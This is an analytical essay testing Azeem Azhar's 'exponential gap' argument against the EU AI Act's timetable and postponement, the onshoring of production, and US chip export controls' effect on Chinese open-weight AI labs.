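The Act's timetable looks at first like a clear example of the exponential gap. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023. The first of the postponed high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, more than six and a half years after the proposal.

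The total is less damning once it is split up.

| Stage | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and passing the law | April 2021 to July 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Planned time to prepare | July 2024 to August 2026 | 2 years 1 month |
| Postponement | August 2026 to December 2027 | 1 year 4 months |

Only the time spent writing the law is clearly an example of the slowness Azhar describes. Lawmakers deliberately gave companies and regulators time to prepare, and the postponement was a new decision by the same institutions.

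Lawmakers also reacted to ChatGPT fairly quickly. In June 2023, less than seven months after the launch, the European Parliament adopted a text that took full account of general-purpose models. Several governments, including those of France and Germany, resisted parts of Parliament's approach, and negotiators reached a compromise that December after a 36-hour session. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Slowness alone doesn't easily explain why the EU regulated the newest technology more than two years before the hiring and education software the Commission already had in mind in 2021. Gstrein and colleagues see the Act as a shift from reactive to proactive governance, though they question how enforceable and future-proof it is.

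Some of their doubt is justified, because a law that is amended quickly can still fit badly. Bruegel points out that product safety law works for products with a single purpose, since a regulator can assess the risks in advance. Nobody can do this for a model that people can adapt to almost anything, and the compute threshold is a rough substitute. The strictest duties don't apply to smaller models, even though these are not necessarily less risky, and as training methods improve, developers can fit more capability under the same limit. The Commission can adjust the threshold without a new law, which is at least the kind of flexibility Azhar recommends. The timetable therefore supports his point about rules that stop fitting what they govern more than his point about speed.

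Gabriele Mazzini, the principal author of the draft Act, thinks it came too fast. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes him telling a Swiss newspaper in September 2025 that alarmism and time pressure do not produce solid laws. If he is right, the Act would have been worse if the EU had written it faster.

The postponement was a political choice. The Commission proposed it in November 2025, and The Observer's *Brussels relaxes AI rules as Trump plays up to tech titans* (2025) blamed fierce lobbying by large technology companies. European officials also hoped that lighter rules would help close the performance gap between the EU and US technology markets, but Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) considers this unlikely. Slow institutions also contributed, since the technical standards that companies needed in order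 to comply were late, but the EU could have kept the deadline and published interim guidance. Even Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), a legal commentary that accuses the Act of overregulating high-risk systems, criticises the postponement for only giving Brussels more time.

### Production at home and conflict between states

Officials who hoped to catch up with the United States were responding to the kind of rivalry that Azhar discusses in his 2021 book. Azhar argues that exponential technologies will bring production back to home countries. Countries will need less from each other as they generate their own energy with solar panels, make parts near customers with 3D printers, and grow food close to cities in indoor farms. Meanwhile, cyberattacks, drones and disinformation make it cheaper to start a conflict, so conflicts become more common and defences fall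 behind. The combination is worrying because states that trade less also lose less by fighting.

Some production is indeed moving home, but in advanced chips governments are driving much of the shift. CSIS's *Export Controls* says the United States licensed limited sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, to China. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials nonetheless told agents that the chip was not allowed into the country. Beijing later let a few companies import some, while using informal guidance to steer buyers towards Chinese alternatives. The book's argument would require local production to have become cheaper, but it had not, and Beijing was willing to pay more for independence.

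Wright's law also works against part of the book's argument. The largest producer learns the most, so a country that starts its own small factory begins at a disadvantage. Azhar seems to accept this for cars. *What 72hrs in China taught me about the future (AI, EVs, more)* (2025), a published summary of a podcast episode he recorded in July 2025 about a visit to China, says he had long expected the learning curve to give Chinese electric cars a large cost advantage, and quotes him predicting "a tidal wave, tariffs or not". Those imports would make the countries buying them more dependent on China. Wright's law is easier to reconcile with that part of the book's argument in energy, because a country that buys Chinese solar panels can keep using them for decades if trade stops, while one that buys gas constantly needs new deliveries.

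Azhar returned to the subject in late 2025, after China announced new controls on rare earths that October. Introducing a conversation with Jordan Schneider, creator of the ChinaTalk newsletter and podcast, he said that both countries were using trade policy, export controls and industrial strategy to shift the balance of power, but that their economies remained tightly bound. They also discussed why attempts to control China had backfired, but the episode's list of topics doesn't establish Azhar's own view.

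### Chip controls and Chinese open-weight models

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China to limit the compute that Chinese developers can use. According to the summary of his July 2025 episode, Azhar thought that developers such as DeepSeek were under pressure and that the shortage might be delaying good models. By spring 2026 he was paying more attention to how they had adapted. In issue 571 of his newsletter, he judged DeepSeek's V4 model slightly worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 but about four times cheaper, partly because of lower compute costs. He wrote that American labs had assumed for years that more compute would bring better test scores, while Chinese labs, short of chips and capital, asked how much useful work they could get from each token, the small unit of text that a model processes. The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *Exponential View #571* also describes the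 issue as presenting efficiency as a strategic response to scarce compute.

In May 2026 his colleague Hannah Petrovic went further in an article for Exponential View, under a headline stating that America's controls "created its toughest" competition. According to PulseAugur's summary, *China's AI labs boost efficiency amid US chip export controls*, Chinese laboratories are two to three years behind in compute, but their open models are only six to eight months behind. The argument is Petrovic's, although Azhar's company published it.

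Supporters of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) calls it shortsighted to treat DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that controls are futile. There is good reason to agree, because a laboratory that gets more out of every chip would also gain more from each extra one, which makes denying it chips more valuable. Chris McGuire, a former US official who worked on technology and national security, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that there are signs the controls are working and that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia.

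Neither side can know how far Chinese laboratories would have got with all the chips they wanted, but a lack of money would still have held them back. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put China's best models several months or more behind and blamed limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Some of the efficiency that Azhar noticed would probably have appeared without the controls, and Beijing's own limits on the H200 chip now add to the shortage. The evidence supports his modest claim that scarcity encouraged efficiency, but it is too weak to support the stronger claim that the controls backfired, since Chinese models might have been ahead by now without them.

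On 10 November 2026 Azhar forecast that Nvidia "will have its wings clipped, and the open-weight camp with it". His forecast followed reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, though Huang disputes that the person is a Chinese asset. The two parts of the forecast are plausibly linked, because tighter limits on chip sales would leave Chinese open-weight developers with less compute for training. The forecast is less than a month old, so there is little evidence to test it against. PBS News reported that Huang told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. His statement may encourage Congress to tighten enforcement.

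Six days after the forecast, Azhar (2026) accepted in *What Anthropic is really listing* that competition from open-weight models put real pressure on Anthropic's profit margins. But he thought that critics who focused on this competition missed the source of the company's value.

Beijing could constrain these developers too. In October 2026 it proposed export controls that worried foreign start-ups and research institutions that rely on Chinese models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply, not actually doing so. American models carry a similar risk. Schneider (2026) recounts in *Emergency Pod* that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June, and that it was offline by Friday after the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access in a private letter. Open weights offer some protection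 because users keep the copies they have downloaded. But those users would still lose access to later models, and at the current pace of improvement their old copies would soon fall behind.

### Does rivalry discourage regulation?

Azhar's closest statement on this is his 2022 remark in Cambridge that a country that bans a technology will lose to its competitors. The remark is about bans, and most regulation is milder. But legislators who believe it may also hesitate to pass milder rules, which would widen the exponential gap.

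Europe's recent history fits that account. In May 2025 the Carnegie Endowment thought the EU would soon begin deregulating because of geopolitical pressure and competition from the United States and China. In January 2026 Bieker and Nolan's *European AI FOMO* identified the fear of missing out on AI as a major reason the Commission changed direction.

China is in a technology race but has plainly not concluded that it must leave its companies alone. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi Jinping called for openness in a July speech, then for security and controllability. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI also commits the state to equal emphasis on development and security, though Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them. The United States has also intervened, with a restriction on Claude Fable 5 that took effect within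 days of the model's release.

Rivalry therefore seems to affect which rules governments make more than how many they make. It gives them a reason to act quickly on chips, exports and access to powerful models, where a rule might protect a national advantage. Rules that protect job applicants or schoolchildren offer no such advantage and impose costs on domestic companies, so governments can more easily postpone them. The exponential gap may narrow in national security while it widens in employment and education, and a single measure of how fast institutions adapt would not show this difference.
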